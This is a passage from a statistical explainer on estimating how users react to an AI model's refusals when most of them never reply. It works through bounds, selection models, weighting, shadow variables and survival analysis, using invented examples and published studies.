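An analyst can also combine bounds from groups that should have the same average. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records imply survival rates of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If their patients have the same true survival rate, that rate must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 50% and 60%.

A provider could do something similar by showing a more prominent reply box to a random half of the users who receive terse refusals. Suppose, in the invented example, that the larger box raises the reply rate from 20% to 40%, and that 70% of the people who reply through it are dissatisfied. The bounds for this half are 28% to 88%. If the box doesn't change how people feel about the refusal, those bounds also apply to the other half, replacing its bounds of 10% to 90%. The provider can sometimes tell from the log that this assumption is false,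 because the two halves can't have the same dissatisfaction rate if their intervals don't overlap.

Chen and colleagues get additional information by using a language model to score each customer-service conversation, for example on whether the agent resolved the request. They assume that among customers with the same recorded traits and the same true opinion, the score is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. In partly simulated tests based on real dialogues, using the scores this way made the intervals about 89% narrower.

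With a yes-or-no reaction, the method can reduce the interval to a single value. Suppose a judge model flags 70% of dissatisfied terse repliers, 30% of satisfied ones, and 62% of all silent users. If it flags silent users with each reaction at the same rates as repliers, the dissatisfied share s of silent users satisfies:

0.7 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.62

This gives s = 0.8, the correct share in the invented example. But the estimate could be wrong if the judge responds to irritable wording and people who write that way are also more likely to reply. The judge might then flag only 60% of the dissatisfied silent users. The flagged share of all silent users would be 54%, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that s = 0.6. Chen and colleagues recommend widening the bounds to allow for differences of this kind. Reactions to refusals at turn 2 are also harder to classify, since the judge has little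 to read besides the request and the refusal.

### How different silent users must be to change the ranking

An analyst who can't defend any particular assumption about silent users can run a tipping-point analysis, which finds how far those users would have to differ from repliers before the conclusion changed. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which concerns patients' reports of their own health, recommends this analysis because it gives an answer even when nobody can establish why the data are missing.

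In the simplest case, the same share s of silent users is dissatisfied under both policies. Total dissatisfaction in the invented example is then:

terse: 10% + 80% × s

explained: 30% + 50% × s

The two policies leave the same number of people dissatisfied when s, the share of silent users who are dissatisfied, is two-thirds. Terse refusals leave fewer people dissatisfied when s is lower, and explained refusals do when it is higher, because more users are silent under the terse policy.

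The shares may well differ between policies, so a grid is better. Each entry below is dissatisfaction under the explained policy minus dissatisfaction under the terse one, in points. A negative entry means explanations leave fewer people unhappy.

| Invented example: silent users dissatisfied after an explanation | 0% after terse | 20% after terse | 40% after terse | 60% after terse | 80% after terse | 100% after terse |
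|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20 | +4 | −12 | −28 | −44 | −60 |
| 20% | +30 | +14 | −2 | −18 | −34 | −50 |
| 40% | +40 | +24 | +8 | −8 | −24 | −40 |
| 60% | +50 | +34 | +18 | +2 | −14 | −30 |
| 80% | +60 | +44 | +28 | +12 | −4 | −20 |
| 100% | +70 | +54 | +38 | +22 | +6 | −10 |

The worst-case bounds of −60 and +70 appear in opposite corners of the grid, and the actual difference of −24 appears where the shares are 80% and 40%. Sixteen of the 36 entries are negative, but this doesn't mean that explanations have a 44% chance of being better, because the analyst chose the grid's spacing and some combinations are much more plausible than others.

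If silent users match repliers, 50% are dissatisfied after a terse refusal and 60% after an explained one, which is 10 points higher. The ranking reverses if dissatisfaction among silent users is more than 12.5 points higher than among repliers after terse refusals, or more than 20 points lower after explained ones. If both differ in those directions, 7.7 points each is enough. Anyone recommending terse refusals based on these replies would therefore have to believe that silent users closely resemble repliers.

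In *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays*, Liublinska and Rubin graph such results for studies that compare two treatments. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two drug trials, evoke and evoke+, whose planned checks included a two-way tipping-point analysis. Researchers can run such an analysis by filling in the missing results with a statistical model, then making the filled-in values worse until the trial's conclusion changes.

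### Trimming the larger group of repliers

All the bounds so far describe everyone the model refused. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) develops bounds for the people whose outcomes researchers would observe under either treatment. For refusals, these are the always-repliers, who would reply to either wording.

The method assumes monotonicity, which here means that nobody replies only to terse refusals. Terse repliers are then all always-repliers, and people who replied only because of the explanation make up this share of the explained repliers:

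p = (explained reply rate − terse reply rate) / explained reply rate

The analyst knows how many of these extra repliers there are but not who they are. Removing the most dissatisfied share p of repliers from the explained group gives the lowest possible dissatisfaction among always-repliers, and removing the most satisfied share p instead gives the highest.

In the invented example, p = (50 − 20) / 50, or 60%, so the analyst removes 3,000 of the 5,000 explained repliers. Of those 5,000, 3,000 were dissatisfied and 2,000 were satisfied, so the 2,000 left after the removal could be all satisfied or all dissatisfied. Always-repliers are 50% dissatisfied after a terse refusal, so the effect of the explanation on their dissatisfaction rate lies between −50 and +50 points. The reply rates are too far apart for the method to determine whether the explanation raises or lowers dissatisfaction.

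If 45% of users instead replied to a terse refusal, with half of them still dissatisfied, the analyst would remove only 500 of the 5,000 repliers who got an explanation. If all 500 were dissatisfied, 2,500 of the remaining 4,500 would be dissatisfied, or 55.6%. If all 500 were satisfied, 3,000 of the 4,500 would be dissatisfied, or 66.7%. The explanation would then have raised dissatisfaction among always-repliers by between 5.6 and 16.7 points, even though about half of all users never replied. Worst-case bounds for all refused users would still run from −47.5 to +57.5 points.

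Lee used the method to study Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people in the United States. Researchers had assigned access to the programme at random, but they could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. Four years later, about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the comparison group were working. Worst-case bounds on the wage effect ranged from a halving to more than a doubling. Removing either the lowest or the highest 6.8% of the programme group's wages narrowed the range to between roughly −2% and +10%. At week 90, when the employment rates were almost equal, the bounds were 4.2% and 4.3%, even though 54% of wages were missing.

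Recorded traits can narrow the trimming bounds, but not the worst-case bounds for all users. Suppose that, among users who replied to an explained refusal, everyone who asked a medical question was dissatisfied and everyone writing fiction was satisfied. If the analyst removes a tenth of these repliers within each topic, the dissatisfaction rate stays at 60% whichever people are removed.

### When monotonicity fails

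The narrow result for reply rates of 45% and 50% assumes that no user replies only to terse refusals. The invented users below break that assumption but produce exactly the same log.

| Invented example: type of user | Number of users | Dissatisfied after terse | Dissatisfied after explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-replier | 3,500 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Replies only to a terse refusal | 1,000 | 150 | silent |
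| Replies only to an explanation | 1,500 | silent | 900 |
| Repliers in the log | | 2,250 of 4,500 (50%) | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) |

The explanation has no effect on the dissatisfaction of always-repliers here, but trimming gives an increase of at least 5.6 points. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) constructs a similar case, in which the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46 although the true effect is zero.

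The analyst can use the log for only a limited check of monotonicity. If the two reply rates are equal, monotonicity implies that the same kinds of people replied under both policies, so the analyst can compare the two groups' topics and devices. A clear difference is evidence against monotonicity, but finding no difference doesn't prove it, because the groups may differ in something the log doesn't record.

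Researchers don't need to assume monotonicity if the two reply rates add up to more than 100%. With rates of 70% and 80%, for example, at least half of all users must be always-repliers, however the wording affects people. Lee credits this approach to Zhang and Rubin and notes that the bounds become uninformative when the rates add up to 100% or less. The rates in most refusal logs would fall in that range.

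### Bounds and confidence intervals

Bounds are easy to confuse with confidence intervals because both consist of a low number and a high one. A confidence interval narrows as the log grows because it reflects the limited number of conversations, but the gap between bounds comes from the missing reactions and would remain even if the log were infinitely large.

The ends of a bound are estimates, so a careful report allows for sampling error as well as the missing reactions. In the invented example, the 10% and 90% for terse refusals each have a standard error of 0.3 points, because they come from 10,000 users. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Guido Imbens and Manski showed that about 1.645 is enough when the bounds are far apart, since the true value can't be close to both ends at once. This gives an interval of 9.5% to 90.5%. A log a hundred times larger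 would only narrow it to 9.95% to 90.05%.

The midpoint of the bounds is not a best estimate either, because the calculation gives no reason to prefer any value between them. For terse refusals, the midpoint is 50%, which happens to match the misleading figure from repliers, while the actual figure is 74%.

### Choosing a policy when the bounds are wide

Some statisticians consider such bounds too wide to be worth reporting. Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a worst-case analysis in their 1954 review of the Kinsey report on male sexual behaviour, but that Cochran later judged the results too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) raises a similar objection to worst-case bounds on causal effects, which often include zero and so don't show whether a treatment helps or harms.

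The objection is fair if the aim is to rank two policies from a log where most users are silent. But in the invented example, the more precise figures from users who replied would lead the provider to choose the wrong policy. Wide bounds at least show that the provider needs better data, such as a follow-up survey of silent users.

A provider may have to choose a policy before such data arrive, and Manski describes two rules for doing so. One of them, the maximin rule, selects the policy with the better worst case. If dissatisfaction were all that mattered, it would select explained refusals, which would leave at most 80% of users unhappy, compared with at most 90% for terse ones.

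Under the minimax-regret rule, the provider chooses the policy with the smaller worst-case loss relative to the alternative. Explanations could leave dissatisfaction up to 70 points higher than terse refusals would, while terse refusals could leave it up to 60 points higher than explanations would. The provider therefore chooses terse refusals, which is a mistake in the invented example because dissatisfaction ends up 24 points higher than it would have with explanations. If the provider can divide users between the policies, it follows the same rule by giving explanations to 46% of them and terse refusals to the rest, which limits the possible loss to about 32 points.

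## Modelling the reactions of silent users

An analyst who wants a single estimate instead of a range has to assume how silent users' reactions relate to the logged data. Weighting and imputation assume that silent users felt the same as repliers with similar requests. Heckman's selection model allows the two groups to differ but assumes a mathematical form for the difference. In a pattern-mixture model, the analyst chooses the size of the difference and calculates the resulting estimate.

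### Weighting each reply

Inverse-probability weighting counts each replier more heavily the rarer replies are among similar users. Let π(X) be the chance of a reply, P(R = 1 | X, T = 1), which the analyst can estimate from the log. Each replier gets a weight of 1/π(X), so if one in ten people with a certain kind of request replies, each reply stands for ten users. For n refused users, the estimated average reaction is:

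(1/n) × the sum, over repliers, of Y / π(X)

In the invented example, suppose the 10,000 users who received a terse refusal had made two kinds of request.

| Invented example: terse refusals | Benign requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused conversations | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Repliers | 600 | 1,400 |
| Dissatisfied repliers | 540 (90%) | 460 (33%) |
| Weight of each reply | 10 | 2.86 |
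| Estimated dissatisfied users | 5,400 | 1,314 |

The estimates add up to 6,714 dissatisfied users, or 67%, compared with 50% among repliers. People with benign requests were much unhappier about being refused, and they made up 60% of refused users but only 30% of repliers, an imbalance that weighting corrects.

Weighting assumes that silent users were dissatisfied at the same rates as repliers, which were 90% for benign requests and 33% for harmful ones. If the actual rates among silent users were 95% (5,115 of 5,400) and 49% (1,285 of 2,600), the true overall figure would be 74%, and weighting would miss 686 dissatisfied users. Annoyed users would then have left more often than calm ones who had made the same kind of request, so the reactions would be missing not at random. A finer classification of requests would help only if it separated annoyed users from calm ones.

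Even an incomplete correction can change a decision. If weighting left the estimate for explained refusals at 60%, they would now look 7 points better than terse refusals. The ranking would be correct, although the true difference is 24 points.

Weighting also reduces precision. These 2,000 weighted replies are about as informative as 1,400 with equal weights, and the loss grows when some users hardly ever reply. A reply from a group with a 1% reply rate counts a hundred times, so a few unusual people can dominate the estimate. If nobody in a group replies, weighting can't correct for that group's absence.

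### Filling in the missing reactions

Imputation replaces each missing reaction with a prediction based on repliers who share the same recorded features. In the invented terse group, it adds 4,860 dissatisfied silent users with benign requests and 854 with harmful ones. With the 1,000 dissatisfied repliers, the total is again 6,714. The two methods can give different answers when the analyst has to estimate reply rates and reactions from many features.

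Filling in the missing reactions with a single set of predictions makes the result look too certain. In multiple imputation, the analyst draws each missing reaction at random from its predicted distribution, repeats this to produce several completed datasets, and includes the variation between them in the margin of error.

Weighting and imputation can also be combined. If m(X) is the predicted reaction of a user with features X, the doubly robust estimate is the average over all refused users of:

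m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / π(X)

Like Kireyev's estimate of lost follow-up messages, this works in large samples if either set of predictions is accurate. It can still be wrong when reactions are missing not at random, because both sets describe silent users correctly only if silence is unrelated to the reaction once X is known.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tested corrections of this kind against administrative records. Statistics Norway had invited a random sample of adults to a survey about the COVID-19 lockdown and linked the sample to records of who had a job, including people who didn't take part. In the group offered the largest payment, participants were 10.8 percentage points more likely than the whole population to have been employed before the lockdown.

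Reweighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status often made the errors worse. It more than doubled the overestimate of job losses, from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points, when the true rate was 9.1%. Machine-learning methods and imputation also left substantial bias. The demographic characteristics were strong predictors of employment, but a chat log may well contain weaker predictors of annoyance.

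### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed his model in the 1970s for problems such as studying wages when only people with jobs have one to report. It has one equation for replying and another for the reaction:

reply: R = 1 if γ′Z + u > 0

reaction: Y = β′X + v, observed only if R = 1

Z and X are lists of recorded features, and γ and β measure how much each feature matters. The errors u and v represent everything not recorded in the log, such as temperament. Heckman assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation ρ. If people who are unusually inclined to reply are also calmer than their recorded features would predict, ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, adjusting for X is enough to correct for the missing reactions.

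Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, show how the model turns the missing reactions into a missing variable. Among repliers, the average reaction is:

E[Y | X, Z, R = 1] = β′X + ρσ × λ(γ′Z)

Here σ is the standard deviation of v, and λ is the inverse Mills ratio, which is the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability. The ratio is large when replies are rare and close to zero when nearly everyone replies. It is 1.40 at a reply rate of 20%, 0.97 at 40%, and 0.11 at 95%.

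The original estimator has two steps:

1. Using all refused conversations, fit a probit model, which predicts replies from a normal curve, and calculate λ for each user.
2. Using repliers only, regress the reaction on X and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and β′X estimates the average reaction of everyone with those features, including silent users.

The second step needs adjusted standard errors because λ is an estimate. Analysts can also fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood. Heckman recommended the two-step method for exploratory work partly because a run cost $15 in 1976, compared with $700 for maximum likelihood.

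Suppose a provider shows a request for feedback to a random half of users after a terse refusal, and the reply rate rises from 20% to 40%. Raters score the annoyance in each reply from 0 to 100, and the average is 50 without the request and 56 with it. The value of λ is 1.40 without the request and 0.97 with it. The coefficient on λ is therefore (56 − 50) / (0.97 − 1.40), or about −14, and the estimated average for all refused users is 50 + 14 × 1.40, or about 69. The model's estimate of annoyance is higher for silent users because the average rose when less willing people replied.

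The two-step method doesn't suit a yes-or-no reaction. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, point out that it has no simple equivalent for such outcomes, although criminologists had often applied it to them. In the invented example from the discussion of bounds, a reply box raised the reply rate from 20% to 40% and dissatisfaction among repliers from 50% to 70%. The two-step formula would put dissatisfaction among all refused users at about 115%.

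A joint probit model avoids impossible percentages by treating users as dissatisfied when a hidden score crosses a threshold. Fitted to the same four numbers, it gives about 88%, which is still 14 percentage points too high.

### Why something must change replies but not reactions

A yes-or-no reaction shows why the model needs extra information. For a group of users with the same features, the log provides the reply rate and the dissatisfaction rate among repliers. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) explains that these two numbers must determine three unknowns: the overall tendency to be dissatisfied, the tendency to reply, and the correlation between the two. Many combinations of these three unknowns therefore fit the log equally well.

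The usual solution is an exclusion restriction, in which Z includes a variable that X leaves out. This variable must change the chance of replying but have no direct connection with the reaction. A random request for feedback could be such a variable. Comparing users who received the request with those who didn't gives four numbers and four unknowns, because only the tendency to reply differs between the groups. But *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* adds that the correlation must be the same in both groups. It would differ if the request appealed mainly to people who wanted to complain.

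A feedback request shown to randomly chosen users is still the best candidate in a chat product, and the provider can check that it raises the reply rate. But the request must not change the reaction, and someone who has just been refused might find "How did we do?" irritating or feel reassured that the provider cares.

Other candidates are weaker:

- **Time of day** affects whether people have time to reply, but also their mood and what they ask about. People with urgent medical questions may be more common at night.
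- **Response delay** may make people leave, but waiting can also annoy them. It also varies with the length of the response, so a slow refusal may be one that gives more reasons.
- **Device** affects how easy it is to type, but phone and desktop users may ask for different things and have different expectations.

Time and device are more useful as features in X. Delay might work if the provider randomly varied it by amounts too small for users to notice, but variations that small would hardly change the reply rate.

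### Relying on the shape of the curve

Heckman's model can produce an estimate even without an exclusion restriction, because λ is a curve while β′X is a straight line. Critics object that the result then depends on an assumption about the errors that the analyst can't easily defend. The curve is also nearly straight for mid-range reply probabilities, so the regression can hardly distinguish λ from the other features.

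Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 people with a true intercept of 0. In a model of user reactions, the intercept sets the average reaction of the whole group. The estimated intercept was almost exactly 0 (standard error 0.13) with an exclusion restriction and −0.55 (standard error 0.56) without one.

Bushway and colleagues found this problem in practice. Of 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of Heckman's method, only four had a potentially valid exclusion restriction. Some researchers reported correlations of 0.9 or more between the correction term and the seriousness of the crime. Bushway and colleagues argue that choosing an excluded variable requires a substantive justification, which no software can supply.

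Puhani (1997), in *Foul or Fair?*, reviewed simulation studies and recommended checking for such correlations before choosing a method. Where they are severe, he found ordinary regression on the observed cases to be the most robust of the simple options. For refusals, that means estimating from only the users who replied. This estimate is more stable, but it may be badly biased, in which case the added stability is of little use.

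Defenders reply that the problem depends on the data. Leung and Yu's *Collinearity and two-step estimation of sample selection models* explains its causes, identifies misconceptions in earlier criticism and proposes remedies. Wide variation in the chance of being observed can help. When Toomet and Henningsen increased this variation in their simulation, the standard error of the intercept fell from 0.56 to 0.14 without any exclusion restriction. Some people in that simulation were almost certain to be observed. Refusal logs may contain no comparable group, since only about 14% of refusals in Kireyev's data drew a reply.

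More recent methods drop the assumption of a normal distribution. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable*, prove that the data can determine how features affect an outcome if at least one feature is continuous and the chance of observing the outcome depends on the features in a suitably nonlinear way. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) reaches a similar result by restricting the form of the selection equation.

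Kim and Lee's method can't separate the intercept from the selection bias, so it can't estimate the average reaction of all refused users. It could in principle estimate the effect of a policy, but only if users with the same chance of replying have the same selection bias whatever wording they received. Refusal wording may well break that condition, as in the invented example, where terse refusals get replies from the calmer users and explained refusals get replies from the angrier ones.

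### When even a random incentive misleads

Statistics Norway randomly offered people no payment, a low payment or a high one to take part in a survey, which provided the kind of random variable Heckman's model needs. Participation was 45.7%, 47.5% and 51.6% respectively. Yet when Dutz and colleagues fitted the model to the participants, it estimated that 83% of adults had been employed before the lockdown, when the true figure was 57%. Replacing the normal curve with a straight line lowered the estimate to 77%.

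The model failed because it took the trend among people who responded to money and extended it to everyone else, even though people had different reasons for not taking part. Some saw the invitation and decided that the payment wasn't worth their time, and they appeared more likely to be employed than those who took part without payment. Others probably never noticed the invitation. They may have resembled the people who answered only after a reminder email, who were less likely to be employed.

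The joint probit model is wrong in the same way in the invented example. Of the 20% of terse users who reply even without the larger box, 50% are dissatisfied. Of another 20% who reply only with the larger box, 90% are. The model therefore predicts an even higher rate among the remaining 60%, but only 77% of them are dissatisfied, perhaps because many were interrupted or had accepted the refusal.

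Dutz and colleagues did better with a model that used both the payments and the timing of the reminder to separate people who declined from people who never saw the invitation. A chat provider would similarly need two sources of variation, one for people who read the refusal and chose not to write and another for people who had already left the chat.

Even without a model, the random payments showed that participation was related to the answers. Among participants, 7.5% of those offered nothing had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered the most. If participation and answers were unrelated, the payment groups' average answers would have differed only by chance. In the invented example, the jump from 50% to 70% dissatisfaction would also show that the repliers' average is biased, provided the box itself doesn't affect reactions.

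### Pattern-mixture models

A pattern-mixture model describes the reactions of repliers and silent users separately, then combines them in proportion to the size of each group. The analyst estimates the repliers' reactions from the log and assumes how far the silent users' reactions differ. *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation*, a 2025 tutorial, explains the usual procedure, called delta adjustment. For a numerical score, the analyst first imputes the missing values as if they were missing at random, then adds a chosen amount, δ, to each.

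For a yes-or-no reaction, δ shifts the log odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If p₁(X) is the dissatisfaction rate among repliers with features X and p₀(X) is the rate among silent users, then:

log[p₀(X) / (1 − p₀(X))] = log[p₁(X) / (1 − p₁(X))] + δ

A δ of 0 reproduces the missing-at-random estimate, and a δ of 0.69 doubles the odds of dissatisfaction. The table shows results for the terse group under several shifts, with benign and harmful requests listed separately.

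| Invented example: odds of dissatisfaction among silent users, relative to repliers with the same kind of request | δ | Dissatisfied among all terse users |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −1.39 | 50% |
| One half | −0.69 | 59% |
| Equal | 0 | 67% |
| Double | 0.69 | 74% |
| Four times | 1.39 | 80% |

Doubling the odds gives the true figure of 74%. The uncorrected figure of 50% would be right only if silent users' odds of dissatisfaction were about a quarter of those of repliers who made the same kind of request. Anyone who reports the repliers' average for all users is therefore making a strong assumption, even if they never state it.

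The log can't show which row is correct. The 6,000 benign requests drew 540 dissatisfied replies and 60 satisfied ones. We would expect these counts if 5,400 of the users were dissatisfied and everyone had a 10% chance of replying. We would also expect them if about 5,655 users were dissatisfied, with a reply rate of 9.5%, and 345 were satisfied, with a reply rate of 17.4%. Both versions also produce 5,400 silent conversations, so they fit the log equally well.

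This is why *Remiod* (2022), which describes software for repeated health measurements, says that δ cannot be estimated from the observed data. Heckman's model has the same problem without an exclusion restriction, because its estimate of ρ then comes from the assumed shape of the errors.

δ has to come from outside the log, and other datasets can provide a range. In Saito and colleagues' ChatGPT conversations, the odds that a user disliked a response were about 2.2 times as high when the conversation ended there as when the user wrote again, which gives a δ of roughly 0.8. Those conversations weren't selected for refusals, so the figure is a starting point at best.

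The shift may also need to differ between policies. *Sensitivity analysis methods for outcome missingness using substantive-model-compatible multiple imputation* (2024) allows the difference between missing and observed values to depend on other variables. In the invented example, doubling the odds for silent users under both policies would put dissatisfaction at 74% for terse refusals and 67.5% for explained ones. The true figure for explained refusals is 50%, and reaching it would require a negative δ.

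The effect of δ depends heavily on how many reactions are missing. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) shifted the log odds for missing expert readings by between −2 and 2, and its estimates moved by less than 0.4 percentage points. With the same shifts, the estimate for terse refusals would range from 41% to 84%. An analyst can narrow that range by arguing for tighter limits on δ, or use a tipping-point analysis to find the shift that would change the ranking.

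### Shadow variables

Sometimes the log contains another measure of the reaction that is available for silent users too. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, call such a measure a shadow variable. If S is the shadow variable, it must meet two conditions:

- Among users with the same X, S is related to the reaction Y.
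- Among users with the same X and the same reaction Y, S is unrelated to whether the user replied.

Miao and colleagues give the example of a study of children's mental health in which some teachers didn't return their assessments. Every child had a report from a parent, which was likely to agree with the teacher's view. Once the teacher's view is taken into account, the parent's report probably has little to do with whether the teacher responded. An exclusion restriction needs nearly the opposite, a variable that affects whether users reply but not how they react.

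For a yes-or-no reaction Y and a yes-or-no shadow variable S, the log gives five independent numbers. Three describe the combinations of S and Y among repliers, one is the share of silent users with S = 1, and one is the reply rate. There are also five unknowns, three for the combinations of S and Y among all users and two for the reply rates of dissatisfied and satisfied users. Miao and colleagues show that the solution is unique if both conditions hold. Unlike weighting, this method allows the reply rate to depend on the reaction itself.

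A provider might create a shadow variable by asking a panel to read each request and refusal and judge whether the user would be dissatisfied. The panel would judge both silent and answered conversations without knowing which were which. As with the judge model in the discussion of bounds, the second condition would fail if a writing style influenced the panel's judgments and was also related to whether users reply.

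A weak shadow variable has little practical use because it magnifies small errors. Suppose the panel flags 70% of dissatisfied users and 30% of satisfied ones. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share of silent users then shifts the estimated share who are dissatisfied by 2.5 points. If the panel flags 52% and 48%, the same error shifts that estimate by 25 points.

Measuring reactions in more detail requires a more detailed shadow variable. Miao and colleagues note that a yes-or-no shadow variable isn't enough in general for a reaction with three levels, such as annoyed, neutral and content. For a continuous reaction, *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) requires at least one continuous shadow variable and further conditions.

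### Asking a language model to guess

A language model can read the request and refusal and estimate how likely the user was to be dissatisfied. Its main advantage is that it can use details missing from a topic label, such as a mention of a deadline or a refusal based on a misreading of the question. If those details explain why some users both disliked the refusal and left, including the model's score in X should improve weighting and imputation.

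But the score doesn't include any observation of how a silent user felt. Suppose two people send the same request and receive the same refusal, and the angrier one leaves. A language model given only those messages has no basis for scoring the two people differently. If its predictions match the dissatisfaction rates among users who replied in each category of the invented terse-refusal example, it will predict 90% dissatisfaction for benign requests and 33% for harmful ones, and the overall rate will again be 67%.

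The analyst could tell the model which users went silent. Any difference the model then predicts between silent users and repliers comes from its training, so that difference is another choice of δ. The choice may be hard to justify, because much of what a language model has learned about people's reactions comes from people who wrote them down.

Guesses that are accurate for repliers may still be wrong for silent users. The analyst also shouldn't count the guesses as observed reactions, because adding 8,000 of them to the 2,000 terse replies would shrink the apparent margin of error to about one percentage point, even though the estimate is 7 points too low.

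The score is more useful as a shadow variable, as in Chen and colleagues' study of customer-service conversations. A language model is much cheaper than a panel, but writing style could skew its ratings in the same way.

### Choosing a model

The choice of model should depend on what the analyst knows about silent users, because models that fit the repliers equally well can give different estimates for everyone else. Weighting or imputation is a sensible starting point, since it corrects for recorded differences between the two groups and shows how much those differences matter.

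| What the analyst has | Model to use | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded features that plausibly explain both silence and reactions | Weighting or imputation | After weighting, repliers match all refused users on recorded features, and no few replies dominate |
| A random variable that changes replying but not reactions | Selection model | The variable clearly changes the reply rate, and other assumed error shapes give similar estimates |
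| A second measure of the reaction for everyone | Shadow-variable method | The measure is strongly related to repliers' reactions, and the solution lies between 0% and 100% |
| None of these | Pattern-mixture model | The ranking of policies holds across a range of δ justified by outside evidence |

Each check can expose a bad model, but a wrong model can still pass. For example, if a panel flags 70% of dissatisfied repliers and 75% of silent users, the shadow-variable calculation estimates that more than 100% of silent users are dissatisfied, so an assumption must be wrong or the sample too small. An estimate of 80% could come from a valid shadow variable or a mildly invalid one.

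Selection models need particular caution. *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem* reports that the standard t-test of whether the coefficient on λ differs from zero can be unreliable when λ closely tracks the other features. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the correlation, remains powerful. However, maximum likelihood can falsely indicate severe selection bias when the errors aren't normally distributed.

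An analyst who has a randomly assigned variable, such as whether users were prompted to reply, should compare repliers' reactions across its groups before fitting any selection model. If a clear difference remains after weighting, the reactions are not missing at random, provided the variable doesn't itself change reactions. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because people who reply only when prompted may resemble other repliers while those who never reply do not. In that case, the analyst should still report how the estimate changes with δ.

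## Following users through repeated refusals and later visits

A refused user may rephrase the request, get another refusal, give up, and return to the chatbot a week later. A provider might want to know how many refused users eventually get an answer, how long they keep trying, or whether they come back. Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live, and it also applies to events like these, which take time to happen.

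The main difficulty is that many users leave before the log can show whether the event of interest would happen. Someone who leaves after a second refusal might have got an answer on the next try, so their record is censored. The censoring is informative if the users who left had a different chance of eventually getting an answer from those who stayed.

### The chance of eventually getting an answer

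In this invented example, a model refuses 1,000 users, and each can retry up to twice.

| Invented retry example | First retry | Second retry |
|---|---|---|
| Users without an answer | 1,000 | 420 |
| Leave without retrying | 400 | 210 |
| Retry | 600 | 210 |
| Get an answer | 180 | 63 |
| Get another refusal | 420 | 147 |

The risk set at each retry is the group of users who are still trying and don't yet have an answer. It has 600 users at the first retry and 210 at the second. The hazard is the share of the risk set who then get an answer, which is 180/600 at the first retry and 63/210 at the second, or 30% both times.

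The Kaplan–Meier estimator combines the hazards by multiplying the chances of not having the event. If d is the number of successes at a retry and n is the size of the risk set:

chance of still having no answer after t retries = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the estimated chance of eventual success is 51%. But only 243 of the 1,000 users (24.3%) got an answer.

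Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 24.3% is the share of refused users who got an answer in the chat, including those who gave up in the total. A provider could use it to estimate how many people went without help. The 51% estimates the share who would have got an answer if everyone had retried until they succeeded or had tried twice. A safety team might prefer that figure because it measures how often persistent users get past a refusal.

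The 51% is right only if censoring is independent. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, explain that this requires the hazard to stay the same when the censoring is known. Here, users who leave must have had the same chance of success at each later retry as those who stay. Even a clinical trial that stops after a planned number of deaths meets the condition, because one patient's death doesn't alter another's risk. If the condition holds only among people who share the same recorded features, *Reference‐based sensitivity analysis for time‐to‐event data* calls this censoring at random, by analogy with missing at random.

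The error can be large when the condition fails. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Informative Censoring*, studied 441 COVID-19 patients in New York who had received plasma from recovered patients. When they treated patients who left hospital alive as censored, they estimated that 43.1% died within 30 days. The true figure, from death records, was 24.0%. The hospitals had mostly discharged the healthier patients, so those who remained did not represent those who had gone home. A chat provider has no equivalent of death records, so it could make an error this large without noticing.

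### Retrying, changing the subject and leaving

If the question is how many people get an answer in the chat, analysts can treat departure as a competing event rather than as censoring. A competing event rules out the outcome being studied. Someone who leaves the chat can't get an answer there, just as a patient who dies of a heart attack can't die of cancer.

Retrying, changing the subject and leaving are competing outcomes for a user's next action right after a refusal. Leaving was by far the most common of the three in Kireyev's data. Over a longer period, a user who retries stays in the risk set (the users who could still get an answer), while changing the subject or leaving ends the attempt. Users who change the subject may return to the original request later, so a study has to state whether they rejoin the risk set.

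The cumulative incidence of an event is the share of all users who have experienced it by a given point. Suppose that in the invented example, 100 of the 400 people who gave up after the first refusal stayed in the chat and changed the subject, as did 60 of the 210 who gave up after the second.

| Invented retry example: share of the 1,000 users | After one retry | After two retries |
|---|---|---|
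| Got an answer | 18.0% | 24.3% |
| Changed the subject | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Left the chat | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| Refused every time, still present | 42.0% | 14.7% |

We calculate the first row by dividing successes by everyone who had just been refused, including those about to give up. That gives 180/1,000 = 0.18 at the first retry and 63/420 = 0.15 at the second. Only 42% of users were refused a second time, so the total is 0.18 + 0.42 × 0.15 = 0.243.

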